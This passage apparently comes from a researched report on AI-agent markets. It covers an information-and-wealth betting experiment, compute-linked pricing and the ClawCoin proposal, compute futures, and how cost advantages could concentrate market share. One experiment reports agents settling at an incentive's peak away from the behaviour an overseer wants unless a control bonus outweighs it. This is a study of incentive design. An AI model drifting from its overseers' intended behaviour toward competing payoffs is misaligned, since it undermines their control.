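One part concerns wealth. Agents bet on the outcome of hidden coin flips about which each has different information. All the stakes go into a pool, and the agents that backed the right outcome share it in proportion to their bets. The theory predicts that for any two agents *a* and *b*

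*G*ₐ − *G*_b = *I*ₐ − *I*_b

where *G* is the average growth in the logarithm of an agent's wealth per round and *I* is the information in its forecasts. The pool's odds are the same for everyone, so they cancel out. Knowing one coin flip for certain is worth ln 2, or 0.693. Seeing it through a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time is worth 0.368. The difference is 0.325, so the better-informed agent's wealth grows by a factor of about 1.38 per round relative to its rival's. Over 40 rounds that compounds to more than 400,000 to one.

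| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth gap equals information gap, to within 0.05 | Held, with a worst error of 0.046 |
| Extra members add less and less to a group's growth, if their signals are conditionally independent | Held |
| The reverse is true of two signals that are useless separately but informative together | Held |
| No group grows faster than the uncertainty in the coin flips allows | Held |
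| Final wealth follows the order of information in at least four of five runs | Held in four |
| Agents with identical information end up equally rich in at least four of five runs | Failed, with two passes and one unusable run |
| Behaviour shifts smoothly as incentives change | No answer |
| Cutting a bad incentive works better than adding control | Inconclusive |

The growth formula is a mathematical identity for agents that make perfect forecasts and bet accordingly, and Qian calculated both sides of it from the agents' stated forecasts. The result therefore mainly shows that the model forecasts well in a simple setting. The live market, where agents chose their own bets, is closer to real trade. In all five of its runs, the best-informed of the three agents finished with at least 99.9 percent of the wealth.

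The failed prediction may be just as relevant to real markets. Agents with the same information often bet everything on one outcome. If random variation in the model's output led one agent to bet differently and lose, that agent was permanently eliminated. Luck alone can therefore create large differences in wealth between identical agents.

The last two predictions come from a separate experiment, in which 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position represented the behaviour an overseer wants and paid a control bonus. Other positions paid an incentive that peaked some distance from that target. Qian expected the agents' average distance from the target to be proportional to *Vg*/*γ*, where *V* is how spread out the agents are, *g* is the strength of the incentive and *γ* is the size of the bonus. The formula applies only if the agents stay spread out, but they bunched together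 in all 72 runs.

All 20 agents settled on the target whenever the bonus was larger than the incentive's highest payout. Otherwise, they usually gathered at or near the incentive's peak. In one setting where the payouts were fairly close, with a bonus of 6 and a highest incentive payout of 8.4, seven runs ended near the peak and one, by chance, ended near the target. Raising the bonus to 6.5 in that setting had no clear effect. Cutting *g* from 0.7 to 0.2 lowered the incentive's highest payout from 8.4 to 2.4, which moved the whole population to the target in all eight runs.

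If larger markets behave like this, small changes in incentives could have no visible effect until one of them changes the behavior of nearly every agent at once. But Qian also paid agents a small bonus for standing close to others, so some of the bunching came from the experiment's design.

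## Why would agents set prices in compute?

Agents might set prices in compute (computing power) because inference is their largest running cost and its dollar price keeps changing. If an agent charges a fixed dollar price, the same income may pay for much less work a month later. *ClawCoin* describes a currency that would address this problem, and the currency performed well in its designers' own simulations. But there are no examples of agents adopting compute prices by themselves in the best-documented live markets, and most of the benefit seems to be available without a new currency.

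### Three arrangements

People discussing "compute money" often conflate three arrangements. Suppose the furniture maker's assistant orders a long report on the timber trade. The research agent expects to spend $10 on inference and plans to charge $12 for the job. One unit is the amount of inference that costs $1 today.

The research agent could ask for $12. It could also ask for a *compute-indexed price*, which is $12 adjusted by an index of inference costs. If inference costs 25 percent more when the bill is due, the assistant owes $15. A *compute-denominated price* would be 12 units of inference, and the assistant would pay, in USDC, whatever 12 units cost that day. The assistant could also pay with transferable claims on compute. It would hand over 12 crypto-tokens, which the issuer would exchange for 12 units of inference or the money to buy them.

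| Arrangement | Price today | Price after inference rises 25% | What the buyer then hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dollar price | $12 | $12 | 12 USDC |
| Compute-indexed price | $12 | $15 | 15 USDC |
| Compute-denominated price | 12 units | 12 units | 15 USDC |
| Payment in compute claims | 12 units | 12 units | 12 claims, worth $1.25 each |

The research agent receives $15 of value in each of the last three rows. An assistant that keeps its money in dollars pays the extra $3 itself. If the assistant bought 12 claims when they cost $1 each, it has already paid for the report, and the issuer of the claims bears the increase.

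An agent can accept claims as payment without setting its prices in units. The research agent could quote $12 and accept 9.6 claims at their current value.

### The case for compute units

Suppose an agent has $100 and every job takes $10 of inference. The balance funds ten jobs. If inference halves in price, it funds twenty, and if inference doubles in price, it funds five. *ClawCoin*'s designers, a team at Virginia Tech, call this quantity *execution capacity*:

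execution capacity = balance ÷ price of the inference for one job

They argue that an agent should keep its accounts in a unit in which this number stays steady, because an agent that can't pay for inference can't do anything.

The price of compute can change more than fourfold within two years. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip that many companies use to run AI models, cost $8 an hour at the height of the chip shortage in early 2024, less than $2 in late 2025, and $2.77 in October 2026, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. A balance of $100 would have rented the chip for 12.5 hours in early 2024, more than 50 hours in late 2025, and about 36 hours in October 2026. The price of inference may not have changed by the same amount, because it also depends on how efficiently the provider's software uses the chip and on the provider's profit margin.

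A shared unit of compute would also make quotes easier to compare. If the price of inference rises 10 percent, ten research agents that quote in dollars all have to change their prices, and they will probably do so at different times. Until they have all done so, a buyer can't tell whether a higher quote reflects more expensive inference or a larger markup. If the agents all quote in units of compute, they don't have to change their quotes when the price of inference rises.

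Long jobs give agents another reason to set prices in compute. Suppose an agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, and the work takes several days. If inference prices rise during that time, a dollar budget that was sufficient at the start may run out before the last agent gets paid. A budget in compute units would still cover the same amount of inference.

The reasons to price in compute are stronger over longer periods. A one-cent purchase over x402 takes seconds, so inference prices will hardly change between the quote and the payment, and the seller can change the dollar price for the next customer. Compute units are useful for balances that agents hold for weeks and for jobs that take days. Most agent payments are now small and immediate, so agents have little reason to switch from dollars.

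Compared with a fixed dollar price, a compute price shifts the risk that inference becomes more expensive from the seller to the buyer. A buyer that earns its income in compute units won't mind, because its income rises with its bills. But the furniture maker sells tables for dollars and would rather know in advance what the report will cost. Compute prices therefore suit agents in the middle of a long chain, which both buy from and sell to other agents. Such chains seem to be rare so far. Ling and colleagues found hardly any payment routes through intermediaries on x402.

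### How ClawCoin would work

ClawCoin is a crypto-token whose value follows an index of inference prices. The index starts from providers' public price lists. Because providers charge separately for input and output, the designers define standard workloads, each with a set number of input and output model tokens. They then calculate what each workload would cost at each provider. For example, a workload with 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens costs $4 at a provider that charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

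Several vendors may offer the same model at different prices. Suppose three of them would charge $4, $5 and $30 for the workload. The one extreme price raises the average to $13. ClawCoin instead uses the median, which is $5. It then combines the medians for different models into a weighted average.

The index doesn't jump straight to the new figure. If the previous index was 4 and the old value gets 80 percent of the weight, then

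smoothed index = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.20

A cap then limits how far the index can move in one update. With a cap of 2 percent, it can rise from 4 to at most 4.08, so the published value is 4.08 and the rest of the change comes in later updates. If the vendors' prices stayed the same, the index would need 17 updates to come within 1 percent of 5. During that time, a ClawCoin would buy less inference than it was supposed to.

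A group of independent computers signs each new index value and publishes it on a blockchain. One ClawCoin is worth the current index divided by the index at launch. If the index was 4 at launch and is now 4.08, a coin is worth 4.08 ÷ 4 = $1.02. Anyone can deposit $102 in USDC for 100 newly created coins, or return 100 coins for $102.

A ClawCoin is therefore a claim on an amount of dollars that depends on the price of inference. It gives its holder no right to computing, so an agent that wants to run a model still has to exchange its coins for USDC and pay a provider. The designers compare the coin to an inflation-linked bond.

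The reserve is the weak point because when inference gets more expensive, each coin is a claim on more dollars, but the reserve doesn't grow. Suppose the system has issued 100 coins worth $1 each and holds $110. If the index rises by the full 2 percent five times in a row, the coins are worth $110.41, and the reserve can no longer pay everyone. Well before that point, the protocol would stop issuing coins and put redemptions in a queue. The designers acknowledge that a working version would need a much larger reserve, a sponsor, or investments that earn enough to keep up with the index.

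In simulations of a rush to redeem coins, the system paid everyone within five updates after a mild price rise. After two sharp increases in a row, it paid 92 percent of the redemptions in that time. When the index kept rising and little new money came in, it paid 61 percent and then shut down. A currency meant to protect agents from rising inference prices would thus be hardest to redeem after those prices had been rising for some time.

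### What the simulations found

ClawCoin's designers ran all the tests of its benefits, using synthetic vendor prices with random fluctuations and sudden jumps. The coin has not circulated outside their test network.

They compared four arrangements. In the first, agents quoted and paid in dollars. In the second, each agent's quotes followed its own provider's current price. In the third, each agent kept a private index of its inference costs and converted the result to USDC when it paid. In the fourth, agents quoted and paid in ClawCoin. The last row of the table comes from a separate test in which eight agents, all using the same AI model, traded for 500 rounds and dropped out when they could no longer cover their costs.

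| Measure | Dollar prices | Provider's current price | Private index, paid in USDC | ClawCoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average work that a fixed balance funds (1,000 without shocks) | 918 | 884 | 987 | 1,000 |
| Largest drop in that amount | 24.7% | 31.5% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Spread between agents' quotes | 0.141 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.041 |
| Tasks completed | 72.4% | 67.2% | 79.9% | 87.1% |
| Failures with one level of delegation | 3.2% | 5.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
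| Failures with eight levels of delegation | 17.6% | 24.8% | 10.8% | 3.2% |
| Agents still in business after 500 rounds | 4 of 8 | Not tested | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

ClawCoin did best on every measure, but some of these results follow from how the simulation works. A balance that rises and falls with the price of inference will always fund about the same amount of inference, and the designers acknowledge that this holds "by construction". The private indexes, which need no new currency, reduced the largest drop by nearly four fifths as much as ClawCoin did.

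The results for long chains of delegation look more impressive, but there ClawCoin also used a blockchain contract that locked up the whole budget in advance and made either all the payments in a chain or none of them. The other arrangements had neither feature. A contract could apply the same rules to USDC, which is also a crypto-token, so the lower failure rate could come from the contract rather than the unit.

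The designers did not test the most useful comparison, in which they would publish one index for everybody and agents would quote prices in its units but pay in USDC. Prices would then be denominated in compute, and quotes would be comparable without a reserve or a coin. The designers mention a shared index run by a central operator, but object that everyone would have to trust that operator. They also say that a crypto-token is not the only way to create a compute-based unit. Their experiments support the case for a shared index much better than the case for a currency.

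### Objections and replies

Model tokens are a poor basis for a unit because they differ so much. A small model's output may be cheap and wrong. *Token Arena* (2026), a proposal for comparing inference services, uses the cost of a correct answer instead:

cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens used ÷ accuracy

Suppose one model charges $1 per million tokens, uses 40,000 tokens on a problem and is right half the time. Each correct answer costs 8 cents on average. Another model charges $5 per million tokens, uses 10,000 tokens and is right 90 percent of the time. Its correct answers cost less, about 5.6 cents each, even though its tokens cost five times as much.

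One reply is to convert everything into a standard amount of computing. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) defines a reference inference unit as the work of generating one token with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a single chip under fixed conditions. A larger model's token would count as several units. But the conversion is hard to do simply. The paper's common formula leaves out computation that grows with the length of the context multiplied by the length of the answer, which made up 42 percent of the total in the paper's reference job.

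*RSDM* (2026) rejects model tokens as a universal measure of value. It also criticizes the kilowatt-hour, which might seem more basic, because electricity prices differ between countries and power is difficult to send across borders.

None of these units measures the quality of the work. *ClawCoin* leaves that to reputation and contracts, which is reasonable, since the furniture maker can't tell from a price in dollars whether the report is any good either. The differences between tokens are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use tokens themselves as money, but they matter less for an index with a fixed list of workloads and models.

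But that list can't stay fixed for long, because models and chips become outdated. Newer chips also rent at different prices. In October 2026, the B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, cost $5.86 an hour. Somebody has to decide when to replace the old models in the index, and each replacement changes what a "unit" means in existing contracts.

A claim on compute loses dollar value when prices fall. Anyone who held a claim on an hour of H100 time from early 2024 to late 2025 still had one hour at the end, while the $8 that hour cost at the start could by then have rented more than four. A compute-linked balance protects an agent against price rises, but the agent gains nothing when prices fall. If people expect prices to keep falling, agents will do better to hold dollars and buy inference when they need it. The protection still has some value because prices can also rise, as the H100's rent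 did by more than a third between late 2025 and October 2026. An agent could sensibly hold just enough claims to finish the work it has already promised.

Vendors have an incentive to influence an index that affects other people's payments. Using the median offers some protection. When the designers had one vendor in five raise its input price by 50 percent, the average price rose by 11.8 percent and the median by 1.9 percent. The cap reduced that to 1 percent per update.

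But the median works well only if the honest vendors charge similar prices. With prices of 4, 5 and 30, the vendor charging 4 can raise its price to 10 and double the median from 5 to 10. The cap would only slow this down, and the designers concede that a vendor could still shift the index through many small changes. A model that only one company sells has no meaningful median, so ClawCoin drops any model with too few vendors. The index also uses list prices, so it doesn't reflect the private discounts that large customers often get.

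People and companies also have most of their costs and debts in ordinary money, which makes pricing in compute harder. Suppose the research agent's $12 report includes $6 of inference and $6 for a person who checks it, and the agent charges 12 units. If inference then halves in price, the 12 units bring in only $6, while the inference costs $3 and the reviewer still costs $6, so the agent loses $3. A compute price makes sense only for the part of the work that is compute. The agent could charge 6 units plus $6, but a price in two units is much less simple. The designers expect agents to hold both kinds of money, with USDC for dealings outside the agent economy. Even ClawCoin's index starts from dollar prices, and its reserve is in dollars.

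Finally, agents already have a convenient unit. Nearly all x402 payments are in USDC, and each new seller has good reason to use the same unit as everyone else. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, Wu (2026) of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance attributes the dominance of stablecoins to agents' need for predictable prices, which more volatile crypto-tokens can't provide. This is a strong objection to a new means of payment but a weaker one to a new unit of account, since agents could quote prices in compute and keep paying in USDC. Even so, they would all need to agree on an index, and any agent that switched before the others would only make its prices harder to compare.

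### Markets that put a price on compute

An index is credible only if it reflects a real market, and the market for compute is still disorganised. *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* (Hindustan Times) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that companies spent about $360 billion on AI compute in 2025. The largest companies negotiate privately, and smaller ones often buy second-hand capacity through brokers on WhatsApp and Telegram. Compute has no single price because chips, locations and rental periods all differ.

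Several companies now publish indexes of chip rents and sell contracts based on them. On 3 December 2026, Compute Desk (2026) announced the first compute futures on a trading venue regulated in the European Union. A *futures contract* fixes a price today for a trade at a later date. These contracts use four indexes, each for a different Nvidia chip. Compute Desk builds the indexes from private deals it has verified, which should make them harder to manipulate than an index of list prices, though outsiders can't inspect the deals.

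The large American exchanges are waiting for permission to list compute futures. Each contract in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) covers 730 hours of chip time, or about one chip for a month. At a rent of $2.77 an hour, that is roughly $2,022. If a company bought one contract at that price and the rent rose to $3.50, it would gain about $533, enough to cover the extra cost of renting one chip for the month. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME planned to begin trading in October 2026 but didn't get regulatory approval in time. The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had asked for public comments in August. It named opaque pricing and market concentration among the obstacles to a mature market, according to Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026).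 The commission had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

There are also smaller markets. Architect Financial Technologies offers compute futures from Bermuda. Luxor, another start-up, sells contracts that guarantee data centres a fixed income per server-hour. Luxor pays the customer the difference if the market price falls below the agreed price, and the customer pays Luxor if it rises above. Architect has also opened a platform where companies that make AI models bid to supply inference. Its founder, Brett Harrison, thinks inference may be easier to standardise than chip time. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) takes a similar view and proposes futures on standardised model tokens.

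Compute has two properties that make such markets difficult. An attempt to trade internet bandwidth in 1999 struggled because sellers' reliability and quality varied so widely that traders couldn't agree on a standard. Compute has the same problem, which is why CME planned separate contracts for the H100 and the B200. Compute also can't be stored, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. If oil for delivery next year becomes much more expensive than oil today, traders can buy oil now and store it, which brings the two prices closer together. They can't do this with compute, because unused chip time is lost. For the same reason, the issuer of a compute currency can't back it with a stockpile. It has to own computing capacity or, like ClawCoin, hold money and accept the risk that compute will become more expensive.

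CME's compute futures treat compute as a commodity, although CME executive Pete Keavey said that "compute has become the currency of the AI age", according to The Full FX's *CME to Launch Compute Futures*. The contracts price an hour of chip time in dollars, just as an oil contract prices a barrel in dollars. For compute to be a unit of account, sellers would have to price other things, such as timber reports, in compute.

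These markets provide an index that neither the buyer nor the seller controls, which a compute-indexed price needs. But they could also make compute prices less necessary, because a company that runs thousands of agents could buy futures to hedge their combined inference costs and let them keep quoting in dollars. A single agent couldn't do this, because one CME contract would cover about $2,000 of chip time and most agents' payments are below 10 cents. Chip rents may also differ from the inference prices that agents pay.

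### Are model tokens already a currency?

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that model tokens already work as money. The survey treats a token as an input to production, a medium of exchange and a unit of account, because providers everywhere bill by the token and companies measure tasks by how many tokens they take. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

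These facts show that people buy many tokens, and that tokens are a convenient measure of how much inference they have bought. Electricity bills also count kilowatt-hours, but households pay them in dollars and don't treat electricity as a currency. Inference quotas also aren't transferable, so tokens can't be used as payment. He et al. add in a footnote that tokens, unlike ordinary money, vary in how useful and informative they are. Gong (2026) warns in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* against confusing the cost of computing, which model tokens measure, with settling a payment.

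The claim about the unit of account is more plausible inside a single company. A manager can give each team a budget in tokens, and *ClawCoin* reports that major AI organisations grant engineers token budgets as part of their compensation. This is close to paying people in compute, except that the budget is an allowance the engineers can't spend elsewhere.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest linking agents' currencies to compute for a different purpose. They start from community currencies, which towns and associations issue to encourage local trade or volunteering. A community that shares computing resources could issue a currency tied to them, which its members' agents would use to buy computing time. For example, a university with 1,000 hours of chip time a day might give each of its 100 laboratories ten credits and let their agents bid for the busiest hours.

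ClawCoin's designers want a coin that anyone can exchange for dollars and that always buys the same amount of inference. Tomašev and colleagues want to distribute computing more fairly and keep trouble in one market from spreading to others. Some of the design principles they review would restrict or forbid exchange into other currencies, so that a community's benefits stay within it. In the university example, a credit would buy less chip time at busy hours, so it wouldn't give an agent a stable budget. Tomašev and colleagues offer this as one possibility among several and don't test it.

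### Has compute pricing appeared anywhere by itself?

Nearly all sellers in the x402 market ask for USDC, even though no one dictates what they charge. This freedom makes the market the obvious place to look for an emergent compute price.

Some live markets have crypto-tokens for buying compute. Wu lists Bittensor and Render, whose crypto-tokens pay for inference and chip time, and also discusses Akash, which rents out computing capacity. These crypto-tokens aren't emergent, because the markets' founders designed them to buy compute. They also aren't stable units of compute, because their prices depend on what investors will pay for them. Akash's revenue in dollars fell during 2025, partly because the price of its crypto-token fell. In parts of this market, investors matter more than customers. Chutes, the leading service on Bittensor, paid out 20 to 40 times as much in crypto-token rewards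 as it earned from customers.

The nearest thing to an undesigned compute price comes from a survey of AI models. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* gave 36 models 28 open-ended scenarios about money. Seven of the scenarios appear to have concerned the unit of account, since each of the study's four topics received the same number of answers. Of the 2,268 answers about the unit of account, 86 (3.8 percent) proposed a unit of energy or compute, such as the kilowatt-hour or an hour of chip time, though no prompt had suggested one. None of the answers about making payments, saving or settling debts did so.

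The institute promotes Bitcoin, and its main finding is that the models preferred Bitcoin. But the 86 answers would be a weak guide to the future even if the institute were neutral. The researchers put each scenario to each model nine times with slightly different settings, so as few as ten combinations of model and scenario could have produced all 86. The models also had nothing to buy, no inference bill to pay and no trading partner who might refuse the unit. The survey shows that some models can come up with compute pricing unprompted, but it gives no reason to think that a market of agents would settle on it. Even in the survey, models chose dollar stablecoins as a unit of account almost eight times as often as compute.

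If compute pricing emerges, it may first appear as ordinary dollar prices. If many sellers independently raised and lowered their prices with the cost of inference, their customers would face compute-indexed prices even though no seller had published an index or mentioned a unit of compute. Each payment would still look like a normal USDC transfer, so an observer would have to compare many sellers' prices with the cost of inference over time to notice the pattern.

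## How can a cost advantage become a dominant market share?

A cost advantage can become a dominant market share if the seller with lower costs passes its savings on to buyers, buyers respond to small price differences, and the seller can serve everyone who wants to buy. To stay dominant, the seller also needs something its rivals can't easily get, such as a long record or a discount. As far as anyone can tell, no live market of AI agents has gone through all of these steps. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) describes dominance and entry in such marketplaces as "largely unexplored".

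In the table, "shown" means somebody has observed the link in a market or an experiment, "inferred" means it follows from published prices or an economic model, and "conjectured" means it is plausible but untested.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents doing the same job have different costs | Shown |
| A seller with lower costs charges less | Inferred |
| A lower price brings a larger share | Inferred, and data on AI models show only a weak effect |
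| A larger share lowers the seller's costs further | Inferred |
| A larger share builds a reputation that attracts more buyers | Shown in simulation only |
| More customers provide data that improves the agent | Conjectured |
| Profits pay for a more capable agent | Conjectured |
| A more capable agent gets better deals | Shown on a small scale |

### Why the same job costs different amounts

The choice of model makes the largest difference. Anthropic's *Pricing* uses the example of a job with 50,000 model tokens of input and 15,000 of output. At the company's list prices in late 2026, the inference for that job costs 80 times as much on the most expensive of these four models as on the cheapest:

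| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 50 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 25 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1.25 cents |

Agents on the same model can also have different costs, because some use more tokens per job. In a test reported in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, a single agent on a small Gemini model spent 0.035 cents per research question and succeeded 48 percent of the time. A group of agents on the same model spent 0.102 cents and succeeded 73 percent of the time. The group cost about three times as much per question, but only about twice as much per success. A single agent on a larger Gemini model spent 1.06 cents and succeeded 79 percent of the time.

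Hardware and speed also affect the price. In December 2024, Anthropic charged 25 percent more for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that ran up to 60 percent faster on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, according to Willison's *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*. An agent pays less if its customers can wait, because Anthropic halves its prices for work it can process in batches, and so does OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

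Both companies also store text that an agent sends repeatedly, such as its instructions, and charge much less to read it again. Large customers can negotiate volume discounts with Anthropic case by case, so outsiders don't know what a particular seller pays. Finally, a company that owns its model pays only the cost of running it, while a rival that rents the model also pays the owner's profit margin.

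### From a lower cost to a larger share

Suppose two research agents both do the example job on Haiku 5.5. One of them uses 8 percent fewer model tokens, so the job costs it 1.15 cents instead of 1.25.

If the two services are identical and every buyer takes the cheaper one, the efficient agent can charge just under 1.25 cents and win the whole market. Its rival can't match that price without losing money. If their costs were equal, each would undercut the other until the price reached cost and neither made a profit.

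Real buyers are less consistent. They may not check every seller, or they may care about speed or an old business relationship. Economists often describe such buyers with the *logit formula*, which Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, applies to AI services. For two sellers of equal quality, and leaving out buyers who purchase nothing, it becomes

cheaper seller's share = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−price gap ÷ *k*))

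The sensitivity parameter *k*, in cents, is the price gap at which the cheaper seller gets 73 percent of the buyers. The smaller *k* is, the more strongly buyers react to price.

If the efficient agent passes its whole 0.1-cent advantage on to buyers, its share is 73 percent when *k* is 0.1 cents and over 99 percent when *k* is 0.02 cents. But a seller that wants the most profit won't pass on the whole advantage. In Besanson's model, the best price is

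price = cost + *k* ÷ (1 − seller's share)

so the seller with the larger share adds the larger markup.

| | *k* = 0.1 cents | *k* = 0.02 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Share if the whole gap goes into the price | 73% | 99.3% |
| HHI | 6,070 | 9,870 |
| Share if both sellers maximise profit | 58% | 80% |
| HHI | 5,130 | 6,750 |

The HHI can't fall below 5,000 with only two sellers, so 5,130 is close to an even split. At the other extreme, when *k* is 0.02 and both sellers maximise profit, the leader charges about 1.25 cents and its rival 1.28. With a cost advantage of 8 percent, the leader earns 15 times its rival's profit.

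The leader's share also depends heavily on the number of sellers. If the leader has 99 rivals that each charge 0.1 cents more, its share is about 3 percent when *k* is 0.1 and 60 percent when *k* is 0.02. The HHI is about 100 in the first case and 3,610 in the second.

The value of *k* for agents that buy from other agents is unknown. The nearest evidence is *State of AI* (2026), a study of the model marketplace OpenRouter. It found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. For a small seller charging about 1.25 cents, that would put *k* at roughly 20 cents, and a 0.1-cent advantage would gain the seller almost no market share. But the study compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it probably understates how strongly agents would react to a price gap between identical services.

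### Why the leader could stay ahead

A human research firm that suddenly won most of its market would have to hire and train people, whereas an agent's owner can start more copies, with each extra job costing about as much as the last. Hadfield and Koh suggest that marginal costs could even fall as output grows, which would push a market towards concentration.

Published prices already give busy sellers one such saving. Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens in the example job are the same instructions every time. If Anthropic has them in storage, the job costs 0.89 cents on Haiku 5.5 instead of 1.25. The stored copy expires after five minutes or an hour, depending on what the seller paid for, unless another job uses it first. A customer every minute is enough to keep it from expiring, but three a day are not. The saving of 0.36 cents is more than three times the cost gap in the example.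 But it stops growing once customers arrive often enough to keep the copy in storage, so it puts very small sellers at a disadvantage without helping a very large seller against a medium-sized one.

A volume discount can help the leader win a larger one. If its extra business gets it 10 percent off inference, its cost falls from 1.15 to about 1.04 cents and its cost advantage more than doubles. If *k* is 0.1 and the leader's price reflects the whole advantage, its market share rises from 73 to about 90 percent, which could help it negotiate a better discount.

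Reputation could work in a similar way. A buyer who can't judge a timber report in advance may choose the seller with the longest good record, and each sale makes that record longer. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which erasing some records prevents buyers from crowding onto a few established agents. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports a simulation in which a few agents with strong reputations could dominate the market, and the ability to do many jobs at once made this worse.

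The argument about data is more speculative. Agents produce records of their work, which a company can use to improve them. Human workers also learn from experience, but a company can copy an improvement to all its agents at once. Hadfield and Koh suggest that this loop may reach diminishing returns later than older uses of data did, but they haven't tested this.

In the last part of the loop, profit increases capability, which in turn increases profit. There is some evidence that capability increases profit. Sellers with the stronger model did better in Project Deal, and Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals. They worry that differences in computing power, data and budgets could compound, since agents can negotiate far more often than people.

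The first half looks weak at the prices in the example. Moving a job from Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 would add 23.75 cents to its cost, but the leader's profit per job is 0.24 cents when *k* is 0.1 and 0.10 cents when *k* is 0.02. The leader would need the profit from about 100 to 240 ordinary jobs to cover the extra cost of moving one job to Sonnet 5.5.

A large seller can more easily afford one-off improvements. If better instructions cost $1,000 to develop, they add 0.1 cents per job for a seller with a million jobs, but 1 cent for a seller with 100,000. The loop is therefore more plausible when sellers spend on development than when they pay for a better model on every job.

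### What works against concentration

Differences in quality can cancel out a cost advantage. If the more expensive agent's report is worth 0.1 cents more to buyers, the logit formula gives each seller half the market again. On OpenRouter, Claude Sonnet 4 was used slightly more than Gemini 2.0 Flash even though its effective price was 13 times as high, while an even cheaper small model was used little, according to *State of AI*.

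Shortages of compute limit how many customers the leader can serve, even if it can copy its agent cheaply. Anthropic caps how much inference each customer can use. If the leader has capacity for only 60 of every 100 jobs, the other 40 must go elsewhere. But a shortage could hurt smaller rivals first, since they often depend on brokers for capacity.

New sellers can enter cheaply and may even have lower costs than the leader. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Haiku 4.5 at ten times the price of Haiku 5.5. An established agent on the older model would pay 12.5 cents for the example job. A newcomer on Haiku 5.5 would pay about 1.6 cents, even though newer Claude models split the same text into roughly 30 percent more tokens. The established agent could also switch, which would make their costs equal. Prices at the top end are falling too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable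 5.2*, that model costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1.

Newcomers can also run *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, or use *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

### When agents bid for jobs

Some proposed markets auction whole jobs the way *Economy of Minds* auctions steps. The winner pays its bid and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the result. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, define the value of a job to an agent as

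value = expected reward − cost of inference

Suppose a correct answer earns 5 cents. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time and spends 1.15 cents values the job at 4 − 1.15 = 2.85 cents. An equally accurate rival that spends 1.25 cents values it at 2.75 cents. A third agent that also spends 1.25 cents but is right 90 percent of the time values it at 3.25 cents and can outbid both. At this reward, 0.1 cents of cost matters as much as two percentage points of accuracy, and cost matters less relative to accuracy as rewards grow.

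An agent that bids its full value makes no profit, so agents bid less, and sometimes the most efficient one loses the job. For example, without the third agent, the first might bid 2.60 cents, hoping for weak competition, and lose to its less efficient rival's bid of 2.65 cents. The market would lose 0.1 cents of value.

In theory, such mistakes can waste up to 37 percent of the achievable value. Trivedi and colleagues prove that close competition lowers this limit:

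guaranteed fraction of achievable value = 0.63 + 0.37*α*

Here *α* is the lowest value the second-highest bidder ever places on a job, divided by the average highest value. If *α* is 0.5, the auction achieves at least 82 percent. The guarantee is weaker if strong competitors are sometimes missing. If each strong competitor values a job at 90 percent or more of the average highest value only nine times out of ten, the guarantee is about 74 percent with four such competitors and stays at 63 percent with two.

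Trivedi and colleagues then simulated an auction among 110 language models on more than 30,000 test questions. They set costs in proportion to each model's size, so the results don't reflect actual prices. The auction achieved 99.2 percent of the possible value, compared with 78.1 percent when the best single model got every question. Many questions suited a specialist or a smaller model better than the overall leader, which is good evidence that varied tasks can keep several sellers in business.

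In a smaller test, one strong general model competed with three weaker ones. Winning bids were on average 29 percent below the winner's own value, and in an unfavourable case the market lost 5.1 percent of the achievable value. Replacing one of the weak models with another strong one reduced the loss to 0.8 percent.

These results are about waste, not market share. An auction that gave every job to the same accurate, cheap agent would waste nothing and still have an HHI of 10,000. One strong rival could protect buyers and the platform from most of the waste while winning few jobs.

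A lack of rivals does more damage when work passes through several agents. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, agents buy unfinished work from one another, as in *Economy of Minds*. When only one agent could take a step, it bid almost nothing. The agents before it couldn't cover their inference costs, and bankruptcies spread back through the chain. With two competitors at each step and costs that varied by up to 50% in either direction, the market survived under two of the four learning methods. With four competitors, it survived under all of them.

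Exact copies of an agent that bid against one another would compete away all the profit and have no reason to take part. Such markets therefore need sellers with somewhat different costs. An owner has good reason to run more copies to serve more customers, but not to let them bid against one another. If one seller drives out all its rivals at a step, it may also ruin its own suppliers.

### When rivals rent the same model

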